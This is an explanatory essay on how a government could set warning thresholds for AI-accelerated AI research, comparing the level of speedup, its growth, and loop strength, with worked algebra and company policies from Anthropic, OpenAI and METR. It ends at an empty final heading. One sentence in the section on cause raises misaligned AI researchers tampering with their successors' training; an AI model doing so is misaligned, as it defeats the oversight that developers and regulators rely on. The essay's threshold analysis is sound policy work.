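# Which measure of AI research speedup should trigger a warning: its level, its growth, or the returns to research

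## Three ways to describe a research speedup, and how they are linked

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable or cheaper to run. People propose changes, write code, run experiments on large numbers of chips, and train new models using the changes that worked. Developers now give part of this work to AI models. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that several leading laboratories report that AI writes most of their new code. No disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

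This creates a feedback loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces the next models. The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but the term isn't much help in writing a rule because people use it to mean different things. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people apply it to any feedback, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and some only to AI that improves itself with no humans involved. They prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

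Governments have reasons to want a warning system for this loop. In September 2026, AI pioneers and executives warned of an "intelligence explosion" that they believe the world is not ready for (Olson, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, 2026). The loop is also hard to observe from outside. In NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), says that policymakers struggle to gauge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the laboratories. Sarma and colleagues add that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research AI does.

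A rule for triggering a warning has to specify what it measures. Companies have written their own thresholds, which a government need not copy. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" one of them, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. A government could base the warning on how many times faster research now runs because of AI, on how quickly that multiple is rising, or on whether each round of progress adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next. People commonly describe all three as "AI is speeding up AI", but they can give opposite signals, and some fairly simple algebra shows when.

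### The research speedup and the labour uplift

The *research speedup* is the pace of AI progress with AI's help, divided by the pace that the same people and computing power would achieve without it. At a research speedup of 2x, a year of AI-assisted work achieves what would otherwise take two years. The *excess speedup* is the research speedup minus one, which is the part that AI adds.

Staff at AI companies more often quote a different figure, the *labour uplift*, which is how much more work a researcher gets done with AI. It is usually the larger of the two, because labour is only one input to research. Suppose AI lets everyone at a laboratory do four times as much work (a labour uplift of 4x), while the stock of chips for experiments stays the same. Suppose also that labour and experiments matter equally, so that quadrupling either one alone doubles total research effort (4^0.5 = 2).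 The pace of research then less than doubles, perhaps rising to 1.6x, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

A gain on one kind of task shrinks in the same way before it becomes a labour uplift. One reader of a post by Thomas Kwa on coding gains at Anthropic pointed out that if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and code is useless without that work, then even instant coding can at most double their output.

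The gap also appears in figures from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, interviews and informal staff polls. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's benchmark scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If both figures were right and nothing else had changed, pace would rise only with roughly the fourth root of labour (12^0.25 ≈ 1.9). It seems more likely that the self-reports are too high. The two figures also cover different periods, since the 12x estimate is for the newest internal model and the 1.9x is an average over about a year.

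The 1.9x figure compares Anthropic with its own past, when AI was already giving some help and the company had fewer people and chips. A research speedup compares the present with a present without AI, so strictly 1.9x is not one either. Estimating the research speedup from it requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It also reports that the headline figure ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4x when other laboratories' models are included. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

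### The growth of the speedup

The *growth of the speedup* is how fast the multiple rises over calendar time. It is convenient to state this as the doubling time of the excess speedup, which is the multiple minus one, because the excess is zero when AI contributes nothing. For example, a laboratory's speedup, measured every six months, might go from 1.25x to 1.5x, then to 2x, then to 3x. The excess doubles every six months (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2), while the multiple rises by a fifth, then a third, then a half. Someone who plotted only the multiple might mistake this steady trend for a sudden one.

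### Returns to research and loop strength

The last measure, the returns to research, concerns how much progress research produces. Progress here means growth in *software efficiency*, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given AI capability. If a new training method matches last year's best model with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled.

*Returns to research*, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. With r = 2, doubling cumulative input would quadruple efficiency. With r = 0.5, it would raise efficiency by about 40%. The natural dividing line is r = 1. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, each doubling of research yields more than the next doubling requires when r is above one, and less when r is below one.

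That reading holds only if research capacity rises in proportion to software efficiency, roughly as it would if AI did all the research and chips to run it were the only limit. People still do much of the work, and experiments still take chips and time, so doubling software efficiency currently less than doubles research effort. *Loop strength*, written L, corrects for this by multiplying returns to research, r, by how strongly better software raises research effort today. If r is 1.2 but doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only half a doubling (about 41%), then L is 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself even though r is above one.

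When L is above one, progress accelerates even if *outside inputs* stay fixed. Outside inputs are staff, chips and data that grow for reasons other than the feedback from better software, such as more money from investors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adopts the term *self-sustaining acceleration* for a growth rate that rises without growth in outside inputs, and gives formal conditions for when this occurs. The paper distinguishes this from full automation. A laboratory with no human researchers could still slow down if ideas got harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved.

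### The growth equation

Economists who study AI research mostly start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. In Tadepalli's notation, the growth rate of software efficiency is

g = δ R^λ A^(−β)

where A is software efficiency, R is research effort, and g is the proportional growth of A per year, which the rest of this section calls the pace. A pace of ln 3, about 1.10, means that efficiency trebles every year. The constant δ only sets the units.

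The exponent λ lies between zero and one and accounts for duplicated work. Doubling the effort doubles the pace when λ = 1 and less than doubles it when λ is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As A rises, A^(−β) falls, so the same effort produces a slower pace. Tadepalli's examples are one-time gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training data.

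To see what makes the pace change, take logarithms:

ln g = ln δ + λ ln R − β ln A

and then differentiate with respect to time. The constant drops out, and the growth rate of A is g itself, so

proportional rise of g per year = λ × (growth of R) − βg

Research effort raises the pace, and using up easy ideas lowers it. This equation also gives r. If the pace is steady, the left side is zero, so g divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/β. Cumulative research then grows at the same rate as research effort, so λ/β is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative research, which is the definition of r.

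Research effort grows for two separate reasons, and the next step pulls them apart. Write ε for the strength with which better software raises research effort, so that a 1% rise in A raises R by ε%. Then

growth of R = growth of outside inputs + εg

with staff, chips and data each weighted by how much they contribute to effort. Substituting this into the line before it gives

proportional rise of g per year = λ × (growth of outside inputs) + (λε − β)g

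Loop strength is r times ε, which is λε/β. So λε equals βL, and the result is

**proportional rise of g per year = λ × (growth of outside inputs) + β(L − 1)g**

The pace of research can rise because outside inputs grow or because the loop is stronger than one. Hiring and chip purchases add the same proportional boost at any pace, but the loop has a larger effect the faster research already runs. A laboratory at twice the pace improves its AI researchers twice as fast and also uses up easy ideas twice as fast, so the net effect takes half as long. A loop weaker than one therefore holds back a fast laboratory more than a slow one.

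### The same loop at different speeds

For example, suppose β is 0.5, the pace without AI starts at ln 3 a year, and outside inputs stay fixed, so that only the loop changes the pace.

| Speedup at the start | Pace at the start (per year) | Loop strength L | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2.2 | 1.2 | doubles in about 2.3 years |
| 10x | 11.0 | 1.2 | doubles in about 0.45 years |
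| 3x | 3.3 | 0.56 | halves in about 1.4 years |

The doubling and halving times follow from the identity. If outside inputs are fixed and L is above one, the pace doubles after 1/(2β(L − 1)g) years, where g is the starting pace. At 2x, the doubling time is 1/(2 × 0.1 × 2.2), or 2.3 years. If L is below one, the pace halves after 1/(β(1 − L)g) years.

β = 0.5 and L = 1.2 are made up for the purpose. The other two values have some basis in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. They take software efficiency to have trebled each year, and returns to research to be about one. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold uplift after a gain of 16 points on the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), the single score per model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. That works out at about 9% more productivity per point. A proportional gain in software efficiency is worth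 about 6.5 points per logarithmic unit (a factor of 2.7), and 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 gives 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, which would put L lower still over that period, but they also expect the loop to be strengthening.

A 2x laboratory and a 10x laboratory with the same loop strength of 1.2 are both in a self-sustaining acceleration. One leaves a government more than two years before the pace doubles, and the other leaves it five and a half months. Learning that the loop exceeds one therefore does not tell anyone that little time is left. (A sustained 10x is extreme, to be fair: at that pace software efficiency would rise about 59,000-fold in a year.)

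Of the 3x and 2x laboratories, only the 3x one would trigger an alarm set at 2.5x, even though it is the one slowing down. A high multiple therefore does not show a self-sustaining loop.

The equation should not be used to project far ahead. If L stays at 1.2, each doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before, and the laboratory that starts at 2x reaches an infinite pace after about four and a half years, which is physically impossible. Loop strength would change on the way, and Cunningham and colleagues allow for "growth spurts" in which an acceleration starts and then stalls.

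### When outside inputs grow as well

Fixed outside inputs keep the arithmetic clean, but no leading laboratory works under them. So let outside inputs treble every year, keep L at 0.56, and set r to one (which makes λ equal to 0.5). The pace now neither takes off nor dies away. It moves towards the level at which the push from inputs and the drag from the weak loop cancel:

g = r × (growth of outside inputs) / (1 − L)

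With these numbers, the long-run pace is 1.10/0.44, or about 2.5 a year, 2.3 times what the same growth of inputs would sustain with no loop. A loop well below one therefore amplifies the long-run pace by a limited amount. At L = 0.5 it exactly doubles the pace, which then rises no further.

This affects how to read a figure like METR's. One would expect the pace at Anthropic to double on the way into a self-sustaining acceleration, but also if the feedback loop were only half as strong as that requires and were supported by continued funding. An official who has only the doubling cannot tell which is happening. If the inputs stopped growing, the pace would keep rising in the first case and fall in the second.

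### A rising multiple with a falling pace

The growth of the speedup has its own place in this algebra, and it is easy to confuse with the growth of the pace. Divide the pace with AI by the pace without it. The factors δ and A^(−β) appear in both and cancel, which leaves

research speedup = (R/R₀)^λ

where R₀ is the effort that the same people and chips would supply without AI. If outside inputs raise R and R₀ in the same proportion, and better software raises effort only by way of AI's help, then the multiple grows at a proportional rate of λεg, or βLg. That is positive for any loop strength above zero. The pace, with fixed outside inputs, grows at β(L − 1)g, which is positive only when L exceeds one. The difference between them, βg, is the rate at which unaided researchers would be slowing down as ideas got harder to find.

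The research speedup can rise a lot while the pace of research falls. In the 3x example, the pace halves in 1.4 years, but the pace that people could manage alone falls by almost four fifths, so the speedup climbs from 3x to about 7x. The two can also diverge when inputs grow. In the case where the pace settles at 2.5 a year, the speedup would keep doubling about once a year, with AI doing more and more of the work needed to maintain the same pace.

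Evaluators can avoid this by dividing the current pace of progress by a fixed past pace, as METR did with Anthropic's benchmark scores. This ratio falls when progress slows, as it should. But it also rises when a company hires more people and buys more chips, so evaluators have to work out how much of the rise to credit to AI.

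## The case for a threshold on the current multiple

An official whose main worry is keeping up with AI may not need to work out how much of its progress comes from AI researchers, new staff or more chips. Evaluators, auditors, courts and legislatures work in weeks and months, so the amount of progress each month strains them, whatever its source.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. In one of the policy's examples, *effective compute*, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows ninefold a year. Three times the compute used three times as efficiently would be a ninefold gain. At that pace, effective compute grows threefold between two reports that are six months apart.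 At twice the pace it grows ninefold, so reviewers would have the same 30 days to comment on a report covering what used to be a year's change.

Assessing models more often would be difficult. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped its three-month schedule for full assessments because teams were putting frequency ahead of thoroughness, and tied the assessments largely to fourfold gains in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a fourfold gain takes about seven and a half months. At twice that pace it takes just under four months, close to the three-month interval that Anthropic had found too short.

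Outside reviewers face the same limit. The Indian Express reported that METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic. In that time, a company working at double its earlier pace would make as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that faster cycles leave less time to verify each model before it helps build the next one.

Some proposed remedies are also set in calendar time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes legislation that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei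 says the delay helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that some safety work mostly needs weeks of calendar time.

All this supports a limit on the current pace relative to some past pace, not on the research speedup in the strict sense, which can rise while the pace falls. The rules below mostly measure pace relative to a past pace.

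A level is also easier to legislate than the alternatives. A statute can define "two years of progress in one" by naming the baseline years, without a growth equation. Company thresholds can also be adopted into law. Frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A threshold on pace can trigger well before AI fully automates research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and objected that the company's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

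### Davidson's 2x and 3x

Davidson (2025) made an early proposal in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, which he describes as a rough research note. He sets the danger threshold at AI that could triple a laboratory's pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four, falling to an eighth in a year. Davidson likens this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training compute, except that the starting point would be far more capable. He thinks a tripling would probably require AI to automate more than three quarters of research tasks, and that the pace might increase much further soon afterwards.

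He wants laboratories to act before they reach 3x. The first warning comes at 2x, when a laboratory has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. The laboratory should then pause unless it has protective measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models and a responsible outside body that signs off on high-stakes decisions.

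The 2x warning works only if the acceleration is fairly gradual. If a single new model took a laboratory from 1.3x to 3x, the warning would come too late to be useful. Davidson therefore adds a second warning, based on what AI can do unaided. A laboratory might pick ten research tasks and argue that an AI that can't do five of them alone won't speed up research much. The test only has to make it very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace of research. Even the most explicit proposal for a threshold on the level of speedup therefore also relies on a capability test.

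### Anthropic's doubling test

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for fully automating entry-level research work and the other for dramatically accelerating effective scaling. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy included a test of whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

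Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate of progress in aggregate capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In its note on the April 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning and ruled out the second. It called the change minor, and perhaps it was for Anthropic, but the two meanings set very different thresholds. On the assumptions of the earlier example with a fixed stock of chips, doubling the rate of progress would take a labour uplift of nearly 8x.

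In the summer of 2026, a twofold threshold could easily have given opposite results for researchers' productivity and for the pace of progress. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though the inference assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for productivity. But its August risk report put the acceleration in progress at less than a factor of two, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) recounts.

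The policy changed again in July 2026. Anthropic now treats the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that likely relate to automation. To meet the second criterion, Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate capabilities to progress twice as fast as it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and twice as fast as the fastest extended pace it has seen without them. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

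"Double" refers to the growth rate, so a year at double the rate produces as much growth as two normal years. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at double the rate. Growth of 18-fold, which might be mistaken for a doubling, would be only 1.3 times the normal rate.

### Other companies' tests, and how the multiples compare

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. To reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement, a model must either amount to a superhuman research scientist or produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The second test is a 5x threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 included a test for AI use that substantially accelerates progress beyond historical rates,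 but it set no numerical threshold.

| Rule | What has to speed up | Baseline | Multiple | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, first warning | software progress | 2020–23 | 2x | 18 months |
| Davidson, danger line | software progress | 2020–23 | 3x | not specified |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress | 2018–2024 | 2x | one year |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | aggregate capabilities | expected pace and fastest extended pace, both without significant AI help | 2x | no minimum, and a forecast is enough |
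| OpenAI, April 2025 | one generation of models | 2024 | 5x | several months |

These multiples can't be compared directly because Davidson counts only software progress, while Anthropic counts progress from all sources. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year. If AI doubled the pace of software progress and compute grew as before, efficiency would rise ninefold in a year and effective compute 27-fold, making the overall pace 1.5x. That would trigger Davidson's first warning but still be some way short of Anthropic's threshold.

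To reach 2x overall, software would have to contribute a 27-fold gain in a year, three times its former pace. So with these inputs, Anthropic's 2x threshold exactly matches Davidson's 3x danger line. A legislator who copied "2x" from one document and the definition of progress from the other could change the warning threshold a lot without noticing.

### Why the multiple has to last

Progress is uneven, so a single discovery can produce an apparent doubling of pace when measured over a short window. If a laboratory makes one discovery worth six months of ordinary progress and otherwise carries on as before, its measured pace is 2x over the six months around the discovery, but only 1.33x over the surrounding 18 months.

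Something like this has happened before. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. An evaluator who looked only at the months around the jump would have had trouble telling it from the steeper trend. Davidson asks for three years' worth of progress for the same reason, since a "fluke" is less likely to produce that much. He would accept one year's worth in six months if AI were very probably, not just plausibly, the cause.

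The longer window delays the warning. If a laboratory's pace jumped overnight from 1x to 3x, its average over the previous 18 months would take nine months to reach 2x. In those nine months, the laboratory would make 27 months' worth of progress at the old pace. With the six-month window, the delay would be three months.

Anthropic's "observe or expect" wording avoids the delay by allowing a forecast to count. The company relied on it in November 2026, when it told investors that it had met the threshold based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. But as Zinner points out, the public can't see enough of the forecasting evidence to judge that conclusion. An outside regulator using the same wording would need access to the forecasts.

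METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from August 2025, uses a very demanding version of the condition. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight people with experience in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records on general questions. They asked respondents for the probability that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018, which means growing at three times the earlier pace for two years.

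The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The sample is tiny, and METR treats the results as only suggestive. A two-year period works well for settling a forecast, because it leaves little room for argument over the result, but it is too long for a warning. A laboratory running at exactly 3x would complete six years' worth of progress before anyone could declare the condition met.

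### Which years count as normal

The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of multiple. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's 1.9x figure for Anthropic compares recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose progress in that period was already 1.5 times as fast as in 2020–23, which is plausible given the steeper trend for reasoning models. Measured against 2020–23, the same evidence would give about 2.9x. The same test scores would then fall just short of a 2x threshold or well above it, depending on which baseline years the rule named.

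With an old baseline, human inventions can also trigger the warning. People developed the methods behind the first reasoning models, and the resulting gains might have triggered a rule with a 2018–2024 baseline before AI was doing much research. The attribution condition should prevent this, but only if evaluators can agree on what caused the gains. Anthropic's July 2026 wording addresses the problem more directly by comparing progress with the fastest pace over at least three generations of models, which allows for spurts that people achieved by themselves.

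Anthropic therefore has to decide when AI's contribution became significant. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused its 2025 speedup, but it believed that its models had been a key factor in keeping the faster trends going. Counting 2025 as a period without significant AI help raises the bar, so Anthropic would have passed it sooner if that year were excluded. AI's help grew gradually, so any cut-off date is somewhat arbitrary.

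Updating the baseline every year would be worse. A laboratory that reached 4x and stayed there would register as 1x a year later, although its regulators would be under the same strain. It may make more sense to choose a baseline pace that regulators can handle. If an agency could keep up with the pace of 2024, that year is a useful reference whatever AI was contributing at the time, and the agency could raise the limit as it hired more evaluators. Davidson suggests a similar protective measure, in which each laboratory would work out how fast it could advance safely with its current processes and commit to going no faster unless it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

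### Direction and cause

A level doesn't show where the trend is heading, and Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its own threshold. Under its July 2026 revision, the threshold is not met if AI makes research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing, because factors unrelated to AI might go on cancelling out the acceleration. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which "has proven difficult to operationalize". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reduces the test to a doubling plus plausible attribution to AI, and judges that Anthropic has already met it. The full text of Anthropic's threshold also requires a judgement about the trend, so the threshold is no longer purely a level.

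This is a serious concession if the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process, and a smaller one if it is meant to protect oversight. A laboratory that holds steady at 3x is not in a runaway process, but its evaluators still have three times as much to assess each month as they did in the baseline period.

The same reasoning applies to a multiple that comes from buying chips rather than from the feedback loop. Defenders of the level can reply that a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous, and arrives equally early, whether chips or the feedback loop sped up its development. Davidson partly shares this view. If progress doubles for reasons other than AI, he thinks many of the protective measures may still be needed, and he wants the laboratory to pause at least temporarily while it works out the cause.

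Forecasters disagree about how much harm a given pace would do. METR's pilot also asked about four extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy consumption within a year. Experts' median estimates were above 18% for every event, and superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when METR asked them to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention, which would take time to overcome however fast the research went. Someone who shares their view could accept that a laboratory has reached 3x and see little reason for alarm.

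Davidson's note also gives reasons to think the cause matters. Chips take time to make and pay for, and rivals can roughly estimate how many a laboratory has. Rapid software progress has neither safeguard, so competitors may suspect a sprint that they can't rule out, and cut corners in response. Misaligned AI researchers might also tamper with the training of their successors, a risk that more chips in human hands would not create. The remedies differ too, because a government can monitor or restrict chip purchases, but has to see inside the laboratory to deal with the feedback loop.

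Defenders of the level could answer that this affects what to do after the alarm, not whether to sound it. That is a good answer if the alarm only opens an inquiry, since the inquiry would start by looking for the cause. It is much weaker if crossing the threshold automatically halts development, because the halt would also apply to a company that had only bought more chips.

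## The case for a threshold on how fast the multiple is growing

A laboratory at a research speedup of 2x could be eight months away from 10x or more than two and a half years away, depending on how fast the multiple is rising. The case for a threshold on growth starts from this difference. A warning is worth the time it leaves for a response, and the present multiple alone doesn't determine that time. McCandlish made a similar point when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that the speed at which progress is accelerating "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". (Strictly, the pace determines that, and the acceleration determines how soon today's pace will be out of date.)

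### The time left before a given multiple

If the excess speedup doubles at regular intervals, the time until a laboratory reaches a multiple M is

**time to M = doubling time × log₂[(M − 1) / (present multiple − 1)]**

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. For the multiple to grow from 1.5x to 10x, its excess over 1x must rise 18-fold, from 0.5 to 9, which is about 4.2 doublings. That takes about 21 months if the excess doubles every five months, and about 10 months if it doubles every two and a half months.

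| Present multiple | Months to 10x, excess doubling every 2.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 16 | 32 | 65 |
| 1.5x | 10 | 21 | 42 |
| 2x | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 3x | 5 | 11 | 22 |

A laboratory at 1.5x whose excess over 1x doubles every 2.5 months reaches 10x slightly sooner than one at 3x whose excess doubles every five months. A 2x threshold on the level would trigger only for the laboratory at 3x.

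While 10x is still far off, a mistake about growth also matters more than a similar mistake about the level. Suppose an official believes that a laboratory is at 1.5x and that its excess over 1x doubles every five months, which would put 10x 21 months away. If the laboratory is really at 2x, the excess is twice what the official thought, and 10x arrives one doubling early, after 16 months. If the laboratory is at 1.5x but the excess doubles every two and a half months, 10x arrives after 10 months.

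Growth has another advantage when the evidence comes from people's estimates of their own productivity. Suppose staff always report three times their true gain over 1x. If the true multiple rose from 1.1x to 1.2x, they would report a rise from 1.3x to 1.6x. The gain doubles in both cases, so the exaggeration doesn't affect the measured doubling time. The doubling time would be wrong if staff exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic. Random error also affects growth more than the level, because a growth figure combines the errors of two readings.

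### What the existing figures show

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks growth in nearly this form. In August 2026 it adopted a model that extrapolates the doubling time of coding uplift minus one. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The model's endpoint is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group's older method used the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would correspond to an automated coder. Uplift is harder to measure than task length, but there is less uncertainty about what level of it would correspond to an automated coder.

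Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates current coding uplift at 2x, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20x. With these estimates, the formula gives 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, until an automated coder. The simple formula probably overestimates the time left, because in the group's full model the doubling time shortens as an automated coder gets close. A 20x coding uplift would also speed up research by much less than 20x, since coding is only part of research.

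The five-month doubling time is a judgement. In surveys of Anthropic employees, coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That is a twelvefold rise in the excess over 1x, which would mean a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months, because the model behind the 4x figure was above Anthropic's usual capability trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further to five, partly out of deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. The two survey figures also aren't directly comparable, because the 1.25x is a median among people whom Anthropic selected for heavy use of its coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey.

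More recent figures are not good evidence that growth has slowed. Taken at face value, the 4x from April and the 12x that METR collected in October imply slower growth, with the excess rising from 3 to 11 in six months, or doubling every 3.2 months. But the two polls asked about different things. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them.

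Estimates of Anthropic's overall pace have a similar problem, because at least part of their apparent growth came from better data. Mowshowitz lists three that came out within about six weeks: at least 1.5x in the documentation for one model, about 1.7x for another, and METR's 1.9x. Treated as a series, they imply that the excess over 1x grew from 0.5 to 0.9 in six weeks, and that the multiple would reach 10x in about six months at that growth rate. But the 1.5x was a lower bound, and Infobae reports that METR's figure exceeded the 1.7x because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. A growth rule would have to require the same method and the same kinds of model at every reading, and evaluators would have to recalculate old readings whenever either changed.

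### Naam's objection

AI research that has sped up may not still be speeding up. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam argued that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. One of Noahpinion's main arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* is that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating.

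Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them and recorded how often its models succeeded without help. The models succeeded on 86% of tasks under 15 minutes. The task length at which they would succeed 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the figure for July was close to the average for the period. This measure barely grew in a year when scores on coding benchmarks rose quickly.

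Naam extrapolates from those benchmarks that the same models should manage tasks of four hours or more, about 16 times as long. The gap mostly matters for a level threshold. If benchmarks always overstated the horizon by a factor of 16, their growth rate would still be right. But Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published that November, finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts predict. If that holds up, benchmarks overstate growth as well.

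METR's November assessment is the main evidence against Naam, though it concerns a different company and relies on an index of benchmarks. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, at Mythos, with an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that the unreleased models rule this reading out. That may be right, but few outsiders can check it. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody can yet run his test on the company that reports the largest acceleration.

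### Anthropic's automation index

Another fast-growing figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index rates research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. The levels that matter most here are AL3 and AL4, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

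Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that laboratories have no standard way to measure AI's share of the work, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

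A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is a doubling every five or six weeks, but the share of work that AI leads isn't a speedup. If AI did that 26% instantly and people did the rest as before, labour uplift would be 1/0.74, or 1.35x. If supervising the AI took half the time that people used to spend on that 26%, uplift would be only 1.15x. AI also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If the 26% were instant, another 65% went twice as fast and the remaining 9% stayed the same, labour uplift would be 2.4x. A 26% share is consistent with all three figures, and with a still wider range of research speedups.

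The growth of the share is also misleading. A share can't exceed 100%, so the index has less than two doublings left and must slow down, even though its effect on labour could be speeding up. In the simple case where AI does its share instantly and the rest is unchanged, going from 26% to 52% raises labour uplift from 1.35x to 2.1x, and going from 52% to 90% raises it from 2.1x to 10x. The share grows more slowly in the second step, while the excess over 1x grows much faster. A growth threshold on this index would therefore be least sensitive when labour uplift was accelerating, which is when a warning is most needed.

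### Three ways to write the rule

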